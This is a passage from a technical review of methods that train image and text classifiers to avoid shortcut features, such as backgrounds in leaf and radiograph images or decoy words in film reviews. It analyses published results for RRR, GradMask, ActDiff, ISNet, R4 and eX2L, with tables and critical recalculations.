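A background that is the same in every image can't reveal the class, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the disc, possibly including its outline. The ordinary network scored 81%, so it had learned a good deal about the leaf, although its maps for inoculated discs marked the agar. With the other fill, the same network scored 50%, as it would if it gave every image the same answer. That fill colour is a mixture of leaf and agar, which probably didn't resemble any background in the training data and may have pushed all the predictions towards one class. The benefit of the penalty is therefore 6 or 32 points, depending on the fill colour.

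The corrected network lost 8 points with one background fill and 13 with the other. A network that ignored the background would have lost none, so training had reduced the network's use of this shortcut but had not eliminated it.

It's also unclear which leaf features the corrected network used. A classifier that detected only visible spots could reach a balanced accuracy of at most about 75%, because half of the inoculated discs have none. The corrected network scored 82% and 87% on uniform backgrounds, so it must have used something else too. This could be an early sign of disease. But the inoculated plants had also spent 48 hours in plastic bags at full humidity, and Schramowski and colleagues describe the controls only as untreated. If the controls were never bagged, the effects of bagging on the leaf tissue could be a shortcut, and a background mask would not cover them.

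A stricter test would swap the agar backgrounds between images of healthy and inoculated discs. The masks needed for this already exist, and the backgrounds would stay realistic.

### Accuracy on the worse class

Heo and colleagues used the harsher fill, the average over all training pixels, and trained a smaller network from scratch on three-colour images. Their two groups are healthy and diseased leaves. The last column gives the accuracy on the better class, which can be calculated from the average accuracy and the accuracy on the worse class because there are only two classes.

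| Training | Average (%) | Worse class (%) | Better class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 87.8 |
| Group DRO | 74.2 | 58.0 ± 4.6 | 90.4 |
| RRR | 72.4 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 76.6 |
| CDEP | 67.9 | 54.2 ± 24.7 | 81.6 |
| Avg-Ex | 76.3 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 88.1 |
| PGD-Ex | 79.8 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 81.1 |
| IBP-Ex | 76.6 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 79.4 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 79.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 82.1 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 81.7 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 83.3 |

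RRR gained 13 points on the worse class and lost 11 on the better one, much as it did on the skin lesions. The same bell-curve calculation puts the two classes 1.29 standard deviations apart for the ordinary network and 1.20 for RRR. Changing the ordinary network's threshold would bring both classes to about 74%, above RRR's 68.2%. PGD-Ex, at 1.67, and IBP-Ex with RRR, at 1.81, separate healthy from diseased leaves better than the ordinary network does.

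The gap in accuracy between the classes is more informative here than it was for the skin lesions. Every test image has the same background, so a network that responds to backgrounds is biased towards the same class each time, which lowers its accuracy on the other class. RRR narrowed the gap from 33 points to 8, as expected if it had weakened the response to the background. Some of the gap could also come from the training data, in which most leaves are diseased. Accuracy by class on unaltered images would show whether it does. RRR most likely made the network less responsive to the agar but no better at recognising disease. Heo and colleagues note that its heat maps covered only a small part of the leaf, probably because of over-smoothing.

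On the plant leaves, PGD-Ex did about equally well whether training could change each background value by at most 0.03 or by as much as 5. This limit made a very large difference on the half-image decoy digits. Heo and colleagues suspect that the cue in the agar is spiky or unstable, so small disturbances destroy it. That would explain why Avg-Ex, which only adds random noise, also helped, and would make the leaves an easier case than a shortcut that survives small changes.

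### Noise behind the leaf

Heo and colleagues also added random noise at three strengths to the background. Each table cell gives the accuracy on the worse class, then the average accuracy.

| Background | Ordinary (%) | RRR (%) | PGD-Ex with RRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour | 54.8 / 71.3 | 68.2 / 72.4 | 76.7 / 79.4 |
| Noise, strength 1 | 43.5 / 59.8 | 66.1 / 71.6 | 67.2 / 69.8 |
| Noise, strength 10 | 38.1 / 57.4 | 53.4 / 68.7 | 60.6 / 69.5 |
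| Noise, strength 30 | 22.0 / 55.8 | 34.8 / 56.1 | 50.8 / 67.5 |

A network that ignored the background would score the same in every row, and none of the three did. RRR protected the network well against weak noise, but at the strongest level its average was almost the same as with ordinary training and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the worse class was 33 points lower than on the uniform background, the same drop as with ordinary training. For PGD-Ex with RRR, the drop was 26 points. The table has no column for IBP-Ex with RRR, the best method on uniform backgrounds, because Heo and colleagues don't report noise results for it.

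These figures show that a network can do fairly well on the uniform-colour test and still respond strongly to what surrounds the leaf. They don't measure how often the networks would follow the original cue, because strong noise looks nothing like agar.

### Large spreads in a later replication

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* repeated the leaf experiment in 2025 with nearly the same network.

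| Training | Average (%) | Worse class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| RRR | 74.5 ± 6.2 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| RRR on smoothed gradients | 69.8 ± 9.9 | 61.9 ± 24.5 |
| IBP-Ex | 75.8 ± 6.4 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 76.5 ± 1.6 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 67.2 ± 8.2 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 79.6 ± 2.4 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 82.7 ± 2.3 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

The older methods rank in the same order as in Heo and colleagues' experiment, but the spreads are very large. As on Decoy DERM, the worse-class figure seems to be the lower of the two class means over all runs, so it is probably too high.

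If the gap between the classes follows a bell curve, a rough correction would put the worse class in a typical run at about 57% with RRR and 52% with ordinary training. This would shrink RRR's gain from 12 points to about 5. The correction would barely change Cert-R4's score of about 80%, because both of its spreads are small.

Cert-R4 also raises a problem for the paper's fragility measure. It reduced the bound on how much the gradient varies by a factor of about 45 in both the background and the leaf. When RRR had a similar effect on the skin lesions, the paper concluded that the network had learned poorly from both regions, but on the leaves Cert-R4 produced the most accurate network.

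### Crosses, hospitals and camera angles

A radiograph's exposure, its markings and the way the patient stands can reveal where it was taken. If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients in a dataset, a network can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, revised 2021), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues asked whether training a network to ignore the area outside the relevant anatomy prevents this, and whether networks with better heat maps do better on shifted data.

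They compared ordinary training, RRR and GradMask with three methods that use masks but don't constrain attribution. All three create a second copy of each image by shuffling the pixels outside the relevant region:

$$\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \mathrm{shuffle}(x).$$

- Masked training uses only the shuffled copies, but the test images are intact.
- ActDiff adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert o(\tilde x)-o(x)\rVert_2$, where $o$ is the output of a late layer, so that the network represents both copies in the same way.
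- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell the two copies apart from the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier learns to prevent it.

ActDiff compares the network's responses to two very different images, so it can detect a dependence that is flat near the training image. But shuffling the background pixels doesn't change their average brightness, so a network that responds to that average would represent both copies identically and receive no penalty.

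Viviano and colleagues scored each heat map by selecting its highest-valued pixels, as many as the relevant region contains. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the region by the number in either. This overlap is 1 for a perfect match and $f/(2-f)$ for a random map, where $f$ is the share of the image that the region covers. A random map therefore scores 0.33 if the region covers half the image and 0.05 if it covers a tenth, so overlaps are comparable only within one task.

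In the first task, which was synthetic, networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. The test images reversed the box's meaning, so a network that followed it would have an AUC of 0, as ordinarily trained networks did. Networks trained with ActDiff or adversarial training learned to count crosses. Those trained with RRR or GradMask stopped following the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best scores. Networks with higher overlap also had higher AUC, except under masked training, where networks counted correctly but their maps still marked the box, which had never appeared in their training images. This resembles the way attribution methods marked unfamiliar watermarks.

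The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in radiographs from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in the validation and test data 90% came from the NIH. In all three sets, the two classes were equally common, and so were the two sources. Earlier work had found that networks used the patient's shoulder to recognise the source, so the mask covered the edges of the image and left a circle in the middle uncovered.

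The third task was to detect pneumonia. Radiographers can take a chest image from front to back or from back to front, and 90% of the pneumonia cases in training came from one view. The validation and test data reversed the proportion. The relevant regions were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia.

The table gives mean test AUC over ten runs and the overlap measured with integrated gradients.

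| Training | Hospital shift, AUC | Overlap | View shift, AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.05 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.08 |

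When a 90/10 split is reversed at test time, a network that used only the hospital or the view would have an AUC of 0.10. The ordinary network's AUC on the view shift was close to that, at 0.20. On the hospital shift it was 0.70, so in that case the network must also have learned much about the heart.

Ordinary training reached 0.93 when hospital and disease were unrelated in both training and test data. Relative to that score, GradMask closed only about 17% of the gap that the hospital shift caused. Its maps improved much more than its accuracy. In maps made from input gradients, which GradMask penalises, the share of top-scoring pixels inside the circle rose from 57% to 73%.

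### Why better maps did not mean better accuracy

Across all the radiograph runs, Viviano and colleagues found no clear relation between overlap and AUC. On the view shift, ActDiff had the largest gain in AUC and the lowest overlap. When hospital and disease were unrelated, GradMask also improved the maps but raised AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

They attribute this to shortcut information that also lies inside the relevant region. The box in the synthetic images is in a corner, where a mask can isolate it, but the hospital and the view affect the whole radiograph. Averages of many radiographs from each view differ in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. A network that used only the lungs could therefore still recognise the view, and its heat map would look correct.

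Viviano and colleagues studied only medical images, and they list small samples and severe shifts among the study's limits. They don't rule out a stronger relation elsewhere. An overlap score can also fall for different reasons: the network may use a shortcut outside the region, it may use only part of the region, or the attribution method may be noisy.

### What the penalty strengths reveal

The results for RRR provide little evidence about strong penalties. Viviano and colleagues searched for $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 10, and for RRR they selected 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, on both shifted radiograph tasks. RRR's overlap scores are almost the same as those of ordinary training, so the penalty probably had little effect. Ross and colleagues mostly used a strength of 1,000, but the values are hard to compare because the two groups scale the loss differently. Stronger penalties within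 the range presumably did worse on the validation data, but Viviano and colleagues tried only about 25 settings.

ActDiff's success on the view shift is harder to explain. When Viviano and colleagues searched over much smaller values of $\lambda$, the selected value was about $10^{-12}$, and AUC was still 0.71. They suggest that the penalty is very powerful on these images because the relevant regions are small. That is hard to believe, because at this weight the penalty's effect on each update should be so small compared with the cross-entropy's that it is lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic.

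One possible cause is the extra pass through the network. A ResNet normalises its activations with running averages that it collects during training, and feeding it shuffled images could change these averages even if $\lambda$ were zero. Shuffling alters most of a pneumonia image but only the edges of a heart image. This would fit the results with a negligible $\lambda$ and no shift, where ActDiff matched ordinary training on the heart task (0.93) but did much worse on pneumonia (0.61 against 0.76).

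Model selection may also have raised the test score. The validation data had the same reversed skew as the test data, so selection could favour a network that happened to associate pneumonia with the opposite view from the one in training. Such a network would do well on this test without recognising pneumonia. Testing on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each view would expose this shortcut.

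In a further experiment, Viviano and colleagues left the training skew in the validation data, as someone who didn't know about the shortcut would. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and took the other settings from the earlier search. On the hospital shift, masked training had the highest AUC, at 0.78. GradMask still scored 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training and 0.59 for RRR. On the view shift, only masked training still beat ordinary training, by 0.43 to 0.37. GradMask scored 0.37, RRR 0.36 and ActDiff 0.33. Ordinary training had scored 0.20 in the main experiment, so the choice of validation data alone can change AUC by as much as many of the differences between methods.

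GradMask's gain on the hospital shift is therefore the best evidence in this study that an attribution penalty helps on real radiographs. The gain appeared with both kinds of validation data, but most of the gap remained.

### Radiographs from other hospitals

Public COVID-19 datasets often have the same problem more severely, because researchers assemble the sick and healthy patients from different collections. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, trained networks on such mixtures and tested them on radiographs from other hospitals. Their method, ISNet, uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score backwards layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. ISNet penalises the scores outside the lungs, whether positive or negative, and the penalty grows with their size.

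The researchers compared ISNet with RRR and with a two-stage system in which one network removes everything but the lungs from the image and a second classifies the result. In one experiment they also added a decoy, a geometric shape that indicated the diagnosis in training. The table gives F1 scores averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Decoy as in training | No decoy | Misleading decoy | COVID-19, other hospitals | Tuberculosis, other hospitals |
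|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.663 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| Lungs cut out first | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.576 |

The first three columns are a direct test, because only the decoy changes. ISNet's score is the same in all three, which is strong evidence that training removed this shortcut. RRR also suppressed most of it, as its score fell by 0.04, compared with 0.58 for ordinary training. But RRR had also become worse at recognising the diseases. It scored 0.458 on test images without a decoy, below the 0.546 that ordinary training reached when its training images had no decoys either.

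The results depended on the attribution method. When Bassi and colleagues replaced LRP in their own method with the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, the resulting model scored 0.542 with the training decoy but only 0.417 with a misleading one.

Without decoys, RRR scored slightly lower than ordinary training on COVID-19 (AUC 0.775 against 0.808). On tuberculosis, it raised AUC from 0.576 to 0.728, but it scored much lower than ordinary training on images from the original sources (0.839 against more than 0.985). The tuberculosis results are what we would expect if the model had given up a shortcut.

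Ignoring the background can't fully explain ISNet's lead in the last two columns. The two-stage system receives no information about the background except the outline of the lungs, yet it gained only 0.10 over ordinary training on COVID-19 and 0.01 on tuberculosis, while ISNet gained 0.23 and 0.17. Errors in cutting out the lungs may have hurt the two-stage system on unfamiliar images. If they didn't, the LRP penalty must help in some other way, perhaps by reducing how closely the network fits details of the training images.

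Bassi and colleagues also asked a radiologist to mark signs of disease without seeing the heat maps, and the marks tended to match the areas that influenced ISNet. The penalty only steered the network towards the lungs in general, so it did not directly produce this agreement.

ISNet's training time grew in proportion to the number of classes. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) introduced versions without this dependence. They also outperformed several other networks on COVID-19 radiographs from outside the training sources.

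Isolating the lungs only during training is no substitute for isolating them at test time too. When Bassi and colleagues gave whole radiographs to the classifier from their two-stage system, its F1 on COVID-19 fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Viviano and colleagues saw a milder failure of the same kind. Their model trained with masking scored 0.50 on pneumonia, no better than guessing, even when X-ray view and disease were unrelated.

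## Backgrounds, colour casts, natural photographs and text

A mask can isolate a coloured patch beside a mole, but not the camera view of a chest radiograph, which also changes how the lungs look. Dembinsky and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by adding three kinds of shortcut to the same images: a patch, a background and a colour cast. Attribution penalties helped only slightly against each. Training on images with their backgrounds removed worked better against the patch and the background, but not reliably against the colour cast.

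### Three shortcuts in one benchmark

The images show grey garments from Fashion-MNIST pasted onto small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as ships and frogs. The network has to name the garment, whose size, angle and position vary. The shortcut is a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background from a CIFAR-10 class paired with the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matches the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The two networks are a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

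Dembinsky and colleagues compared four additions to the ordinary loss:

- Sufficiency also trains the network on a copy of the image that shows only the garment, on a plain background.
- Uncertainty covers the garment and trains the network to give all ten classes equal probability.
- Invariance penalises the share of the input-gradient map that lies outside the garment.
- Alignment penalises the difference in direction between the map and the garment's mask, measured by cosine similarity.

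Sufficiency and uncertainty change the training images, while invariance and alignment constrain attribution. Invariance is the closest to RRR, but it penalises relative attribution rather than absolute gradients, as Rao and colleagues' penalty also does.

With randomised shortcuts, sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the attribution penalties. Improvements were largest at high correlations, where the ordinary network relied most on the shortcut. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training data contained no shortcut.

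Sufficiency did best against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when only the garment is left. A colour cast also tints the garment, so the garment-only copy still contains the shortcut. Invariance has the same weakness, because it allows any amount of attribution on the tinted garment. The two attribution penalties came closer to sufficiency against colour casts, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

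### Garment-only and shortcut-only images

Dembinsky and colleagues tested networks on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone, with the shortcut always matching the correct class. Networks trained with patches did better on the patch alone than on the garment alone, even when the patch had matched the class in only half of the training images. Networks trained with backgrounds or colour casts did better on the shortcut alone only when it had been highly correlated with the class in training.

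Sufficiency produced the clearest shift towards using the garment. However, the garment-only test images have the same format as the copies that sufficiency trains on, so practice with that format could explain part of the shift. Uncertainty has a similar advantage on shortcut-only images, because it trains the network to make uncertain predictions when there is no garment. A network trained this way could still rely on the patch whenever a garment is visible. Accuracy with randomised shortcuts is better evidence, because neither method trains on such images. Sufficiency still improved accuracy on this test, while uncertainty rarely did.

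### Attribution that moves further than behaviour

Invariance and alignment improved the heat maps most, raising the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average. For input-gradient maps, this share is almost exactly 1 minus the invariance penalty, although the penalty uses the map for the correct class and the evaluation uses the map for the predicted class. A higher share on these maps therefore mainly confirms that the penalty also stays low on new images.

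The other attribution methods are therefore more informative. The improvement carried over to smoothed gradients and integrated gradients, which are closely related to the penalised score. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Friedrich and colleagues found the same pattern on the decoy digits, where LIME still highlighted the swatch after RRR.

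Dembinsky and colleagues then tested whether the maps matched the network's behaviour. They removed pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with those the map ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. Their decaying degradation score (DDS) is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^{3},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. $M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after $i$ steps of removing the highest-ranked pixels, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. The weights $w_i$ make the early steps count most. A good map should have a high score, because removing its top pixels changes the prediction early.

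In the most striking case, a ResNet-18 was trained with all four additions on data where the patch matched the garment 95% of the time. Training raised its accuracy with randomised patches and on the garment alone, lowered its accuracy on the patch alone, and moved its maps onto the garment. But DDS fell for all the attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had changed the maps more than the network's behaviour, so the network was still sensitive to features the maps no longer marked.

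DDS could also have fallen because the network switched from a small shortcut, the patch, to a large core feature, the garment. If a network relies on a small patch, removing the top 5% of pixels can change its prediction immediately. A network that relies on a whole garment may keep its prediction for several steps, even if the map ranks every pixel correctly. With 20 steps, the map loses 47% of the highest possible score if the prediction stays the same for the first three. Repainting the patch and counting the changed predictions would directly measure how much the network still depends on it. The case also provides little evidence about attribution penalties on their own, since the network had trained on garment-only images too.

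The benchmark probably understates what these penalties can do. Both penalties used plain input gradients and strengths of at most 1, even though the invariance penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. Dembinsky and colleagues report that stronger penalties within this range barely changed the maps further, but accuracy might still have kept rising. They also kept weight decay fixed, which RRR has often needed to work well. However, they chose the penalty strength by accuracy on the randomised test set, which slightly inflates every method's results. The images are also synthetic, and real shortcuts are rarely so cleanly separated from the object.

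### Salient ImageNet

Salient ImageNet adds masks to ImageNet photographs, marking core features and regions that people judged irrelevant. Heo and colleagues used about 600 photographs from six of the dataset's 232 classes, including gorillas, dragonflies and rhinoceros beetles. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. In 2025, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* repeated the experiment with the same kind of network.

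Neither study had photographs in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong class. Both relied on relative core sensitivity (RCS), which compares the effects of noise inside and outside the core region. The table gives percentages, with RCS multiplied by 100.

| Training | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy with noise on the shortcut, 2023 | RCS, 2023 | Accuracy, 2025 | RCS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 87.5 | 47.9 | 99.10 | 48.48 |
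| RRR | 88.3 | 82.2 | 52.5 | 95.53 | 51.56 |
| RRR on smoothed gradients | – | – | – | 96.42 | 53.42 |
| PGD-Ex | 93.8 | 90.2 | 58.7 | – | – |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 94.6 | 93.8 | 65.0 | – | – |
| Rand-R4 | – | – | – | 98.21 | 62.43 |
| Adv-R4 | – | – | – | 99.10 | 68.51 |

RRR had a slightly higher RCS than ordinary training in both studies, but this doesn't mean that it ignored the background better. When the average of the two noisy accuracies is above one half, the definition of RCS can be rearranged as

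$$\frac{\text{error rate with noise on the object}}{\text{error rate with noise elsewhere}} = \frac{1+\mathrm{RCS}}{1-\mathrm{RCS}} .$$

In the 2023 experiment, this ratio was 2.8 for ordinary training, 3.2 for RRR and 4.7 for PGD-Ex with RRR. It can rise because a network is more robust to noise in the background or less robust to noise on the object.

The third column helps distinguish these explanations. Its noise was four times as strong as the noise used for RCS. If weaker noise does no more damage than stronger noise, the RRR network's accuracy with the weaker noise in the background was between 82.2% and 88.3%. Its RCS then implies an accuracy of 43% to 62% with noise on the object. The same calculation gives 64% to 90% for ordinary training. RRR's RCS was therefore higher because its network was less accurate with noise on the object.

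With PGD-Ex and RRR, strong noise on the shortcut region lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 8.9 points for ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 1.8 points lower than with ordinary training, as one might expect if the model had stopped using a useful cue.

In the 2025 results, Adv-R4 had the highest RCS with no loss of accuracy. But the test set was probably very small, because all five accuracies are multiples of 1/112, as they would be if it contained 112 photographs. With that many, ordinary training and Adv-R4 would each have made one error, and RRR would have made five. The paper gives no standard deviations for this dataset. The photographs also come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network may already have seen many of them.

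### Small datasets and narrow masks

RRR has done poorly when there are few training images. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained networks on simple drawings and on photographs of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, whose beaks differ in size. They compared RRR with their own method, which trains a layer to make the features of the whole image resemble those of the marked region alone.

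Some of Tao and Shokri's tests changed the drawings but kept the rule for classifying them. For example, a network that had learned to distinguish foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads had to classify plain triangles and circles. RRR beat ordinary training in only 5 of 14 such comparisons, while their method did so in 13. Their method also did best when the training images contained squares whose position or colour revealed the class and the test images had no squares.

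The masks may explain part of RRR's poor results. The marked region on a fox was just one corner of its head. If the penalty covered everything else, it also discouraged the network from using most of the core feature. Enlarged masks had also done the most damage to R4.

### Shifted backgrounds without masks

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, avoid masks by training a second network to recognise the shortcut, such as the type of background. Their method, eX2L, penalises overlap between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps. The full loss is

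$$\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda_c\, \ell(x, c; \phi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\, S\big(G^{y}, G^{c}\big),$$

where $y$ is the label, $c$ the shortcut, $\theta$ and $\phi$ the parameters of the two networks, $G^y$ and $G^c$ their maps, and $S$ a measure of similarity. Each training image needs a label for the shortcut, but nobody has to mark where it is.

A network could keep this penalty low and still use the background as a shortcut. A forest or a beach usually fills most of a photograph, so the main network could recognise it from one side of the image while the second network recognises it from the other. Training on the penalty also updates the second network, so the overlap can fall because that network now uses a different part of the image.

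Medina and colleagues tested eX2L on four benchmarks in which the link between shortcut and label changes between training and testing. Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dog breeds against backgrounds that change at test time. In coloured MNIST, the shortcut is the digit's colour. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it is the person's gender, which is correlated with blond hair. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

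| Training | Coloured MNIST (%) | Waterbirds (%) | Spawrious, easy (%) | Spawrious, hard (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 39.6 |
| Group DRO | 63.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 54.4 | 84.1 |
| eX2L, mean absolute error | 67.6 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 82.6 |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 66.2 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 64.3 | 84.1 |

The large gains over ordinary training come mostly from eX2L's balanced sampling. eX2L drew its training images equally from every combination of label and shortcut, which by itself breaks the link between them, while ordinary training drew them at random. When Medina and colleagues tried eX2L with random sampling on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy on validation data was between 16% and 53%, depending on the similarity measure. With balanced sampling it was between 80% and 86%.

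Group DRO is a fairer comparison because it used the same balanced sampling. eX2L gained 1.5 points over Group DRO on Waterbirds, gained nothing on CelebA, lost 2.3 points on the easy version of Spawrious, and gained 3.8 points on coloured MNIST. A quarter of the coloured MNIST labels are deliberately wrong, so no method can be expected to score above about 75% there.

The penalty has a large advantage only on the hard version of Spawrious, 11.9 points, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points between runs. The 11.9-point advantage came from the best of five similarity measures. The five averaged 53.8%, slightly below group DRO, and one scored 38.0%. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, the best measure's advantage shrank to 2.8 points. The penalty may help with some unfamiliar backgrounds, but these results don't show that it does so reliably.

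### Decoy words in film reviews

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* also built a decoy benchmark for text from IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Every positive training review begins with the added word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review contains one of the two words, chosen at random and inserted at a random position. The classifier is BERT, a pretrained language model.

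| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| RRR | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| RRR on smoothed gradients | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

Ordinary training did no better than guessing. If the groups combine the review's sentiment with the added word, a worst-group accuracy of 0.1% means the network almost always followed the word. If the groups are just positive and negative reviews, the network gave nearly every review the same label. That could have happened because the added word had moved from its usual place at the start, rather than because it had the wrong meaning.

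The paper reports no score for BERT trained without decoys, but it should be between Adv-R4's 86.8% and 100%. RRR therefore closed between 43% and 58% of the gap, and Adv-R4 closed at least 74%.

A detail of the text version of RRR may explain much of this difference. It penalises the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the decoy word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label and $z$ its log-odds. Then

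$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial x} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} .$$

A network that follows the decoy classifies every training review correctly and with high confidence. At $p = 0.99$, the penalised gradient is 1% of the gradient of the log-odds, so the penalty hardly discourages the shortcut. The original RRR loss avoids this problem by summing the log probabilities of all classes.

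Adv-R4 swaps shortcut words to enlarge the gradient. If it replaces "spielberg" with "jonah" in a positive review, a network that follows the decoy becomes confidently wrong. When the probability of the correct label is $p = 0.01$, the gradient is 99% of the slope, and the penalty takes full effect. With Adv-R4, the network can therefore be trained on the same kind of swap that the test uses. An obvious comparison would be to simply train on reviews with swapped decoys and unchanged labels, but the paper doesn't include it.

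### When only the penalised map changes

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested the premise behind these methods on text without inserted decoys. They trained a language model to classify the sentiment of short film reviews, with a penalty that pushed its attribution towards the words that justify the label rather than away from a known shortcut. They then tested it on four other review sets, drawn from IMDB, Amazon, Yelp and longer film reviews.

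One version of the penalty acts on the top layer's attention, the weights that layer uses to combine information from different words. Another acts on attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers. Ferreira and colleagues either added the penalty to the loss, as RRR does, or required it to stay below a strict limit.

The table shows how well each attribution method ranked the justifying words above the others. A random ranking scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. The ALTI and DecompX methods trace information through the whole network, and neither was used as a training signal. The last column is this report's own average of the F1 scores on the four other collections, where each score is a mean over 15 runs.

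| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention penalty, added | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Rollout penalty, added | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Attention penalty, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Rollout penalty, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 88.1 |

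Adding the attention penalty more than doubled the score for top-layer attention but barely changed most of the others. By the top layer, the representation of each word already contains information about the rest of the review. The model can therefore attend to "wonderful" there and still use information it took from other words in lower layers. Ferreira and colleagues found that the plausibility of attention improved only in the top layer, which fits this explanation.

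The small gains on other reviews don't seem to come from the model relying on the justifying words. The added rollout penalty raised F1 by almost as much as the attention penalty without noticeably changing any of the maps. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the average gain came from fewer runs doing badly on unfamiliar reviews.

The strict limit on rollout changed all the maps, so the model probably relied more on the marked words, but its F1 fell by about two points. The drop doesn't show that ignoring a real shortcut would hurt, because words outside the marked set can carry legitimate information about sentiment and none of the test collections reversed a known shortcut. The experiment shows more clearly that a model can satisfy a penalty on a single layer without much change in what it uses.

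### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most of these experiments vary one known shortcut, but real data often contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can make it rely more on others. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, lists interactions between shortcuts as an open problem.

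Penalising one shortcut can make a model rely more on another, as a linear example shows. Suppose a core feature and two shortcuts each equal the target plus independent noise, with precisions (the inverse of the noise variance) of 1, 4 and 2. A model that weights each feature by its precision gives 14% of the weight to the core feature, 57% to the stronger shortcut and 29% to the weaker one. If a penalty removes the stronger shortcut, the core feature's share rises to 33% and the weaker shortcut's to 67%. The model would then do clearly better on a test that randomises only the penalised shortcut, but worse on one that reverses the other.

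*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* accepts this as a limitation but attributes it mainly to incomplete masks. If the masks covered every shortcut, the penalty would leave the model no other shortcut to switch to. Masking everything except the object comes close to covering them all when the shortcuts lie in the background, but it doesn't help with a colour cast, which the model can still detect on the object.
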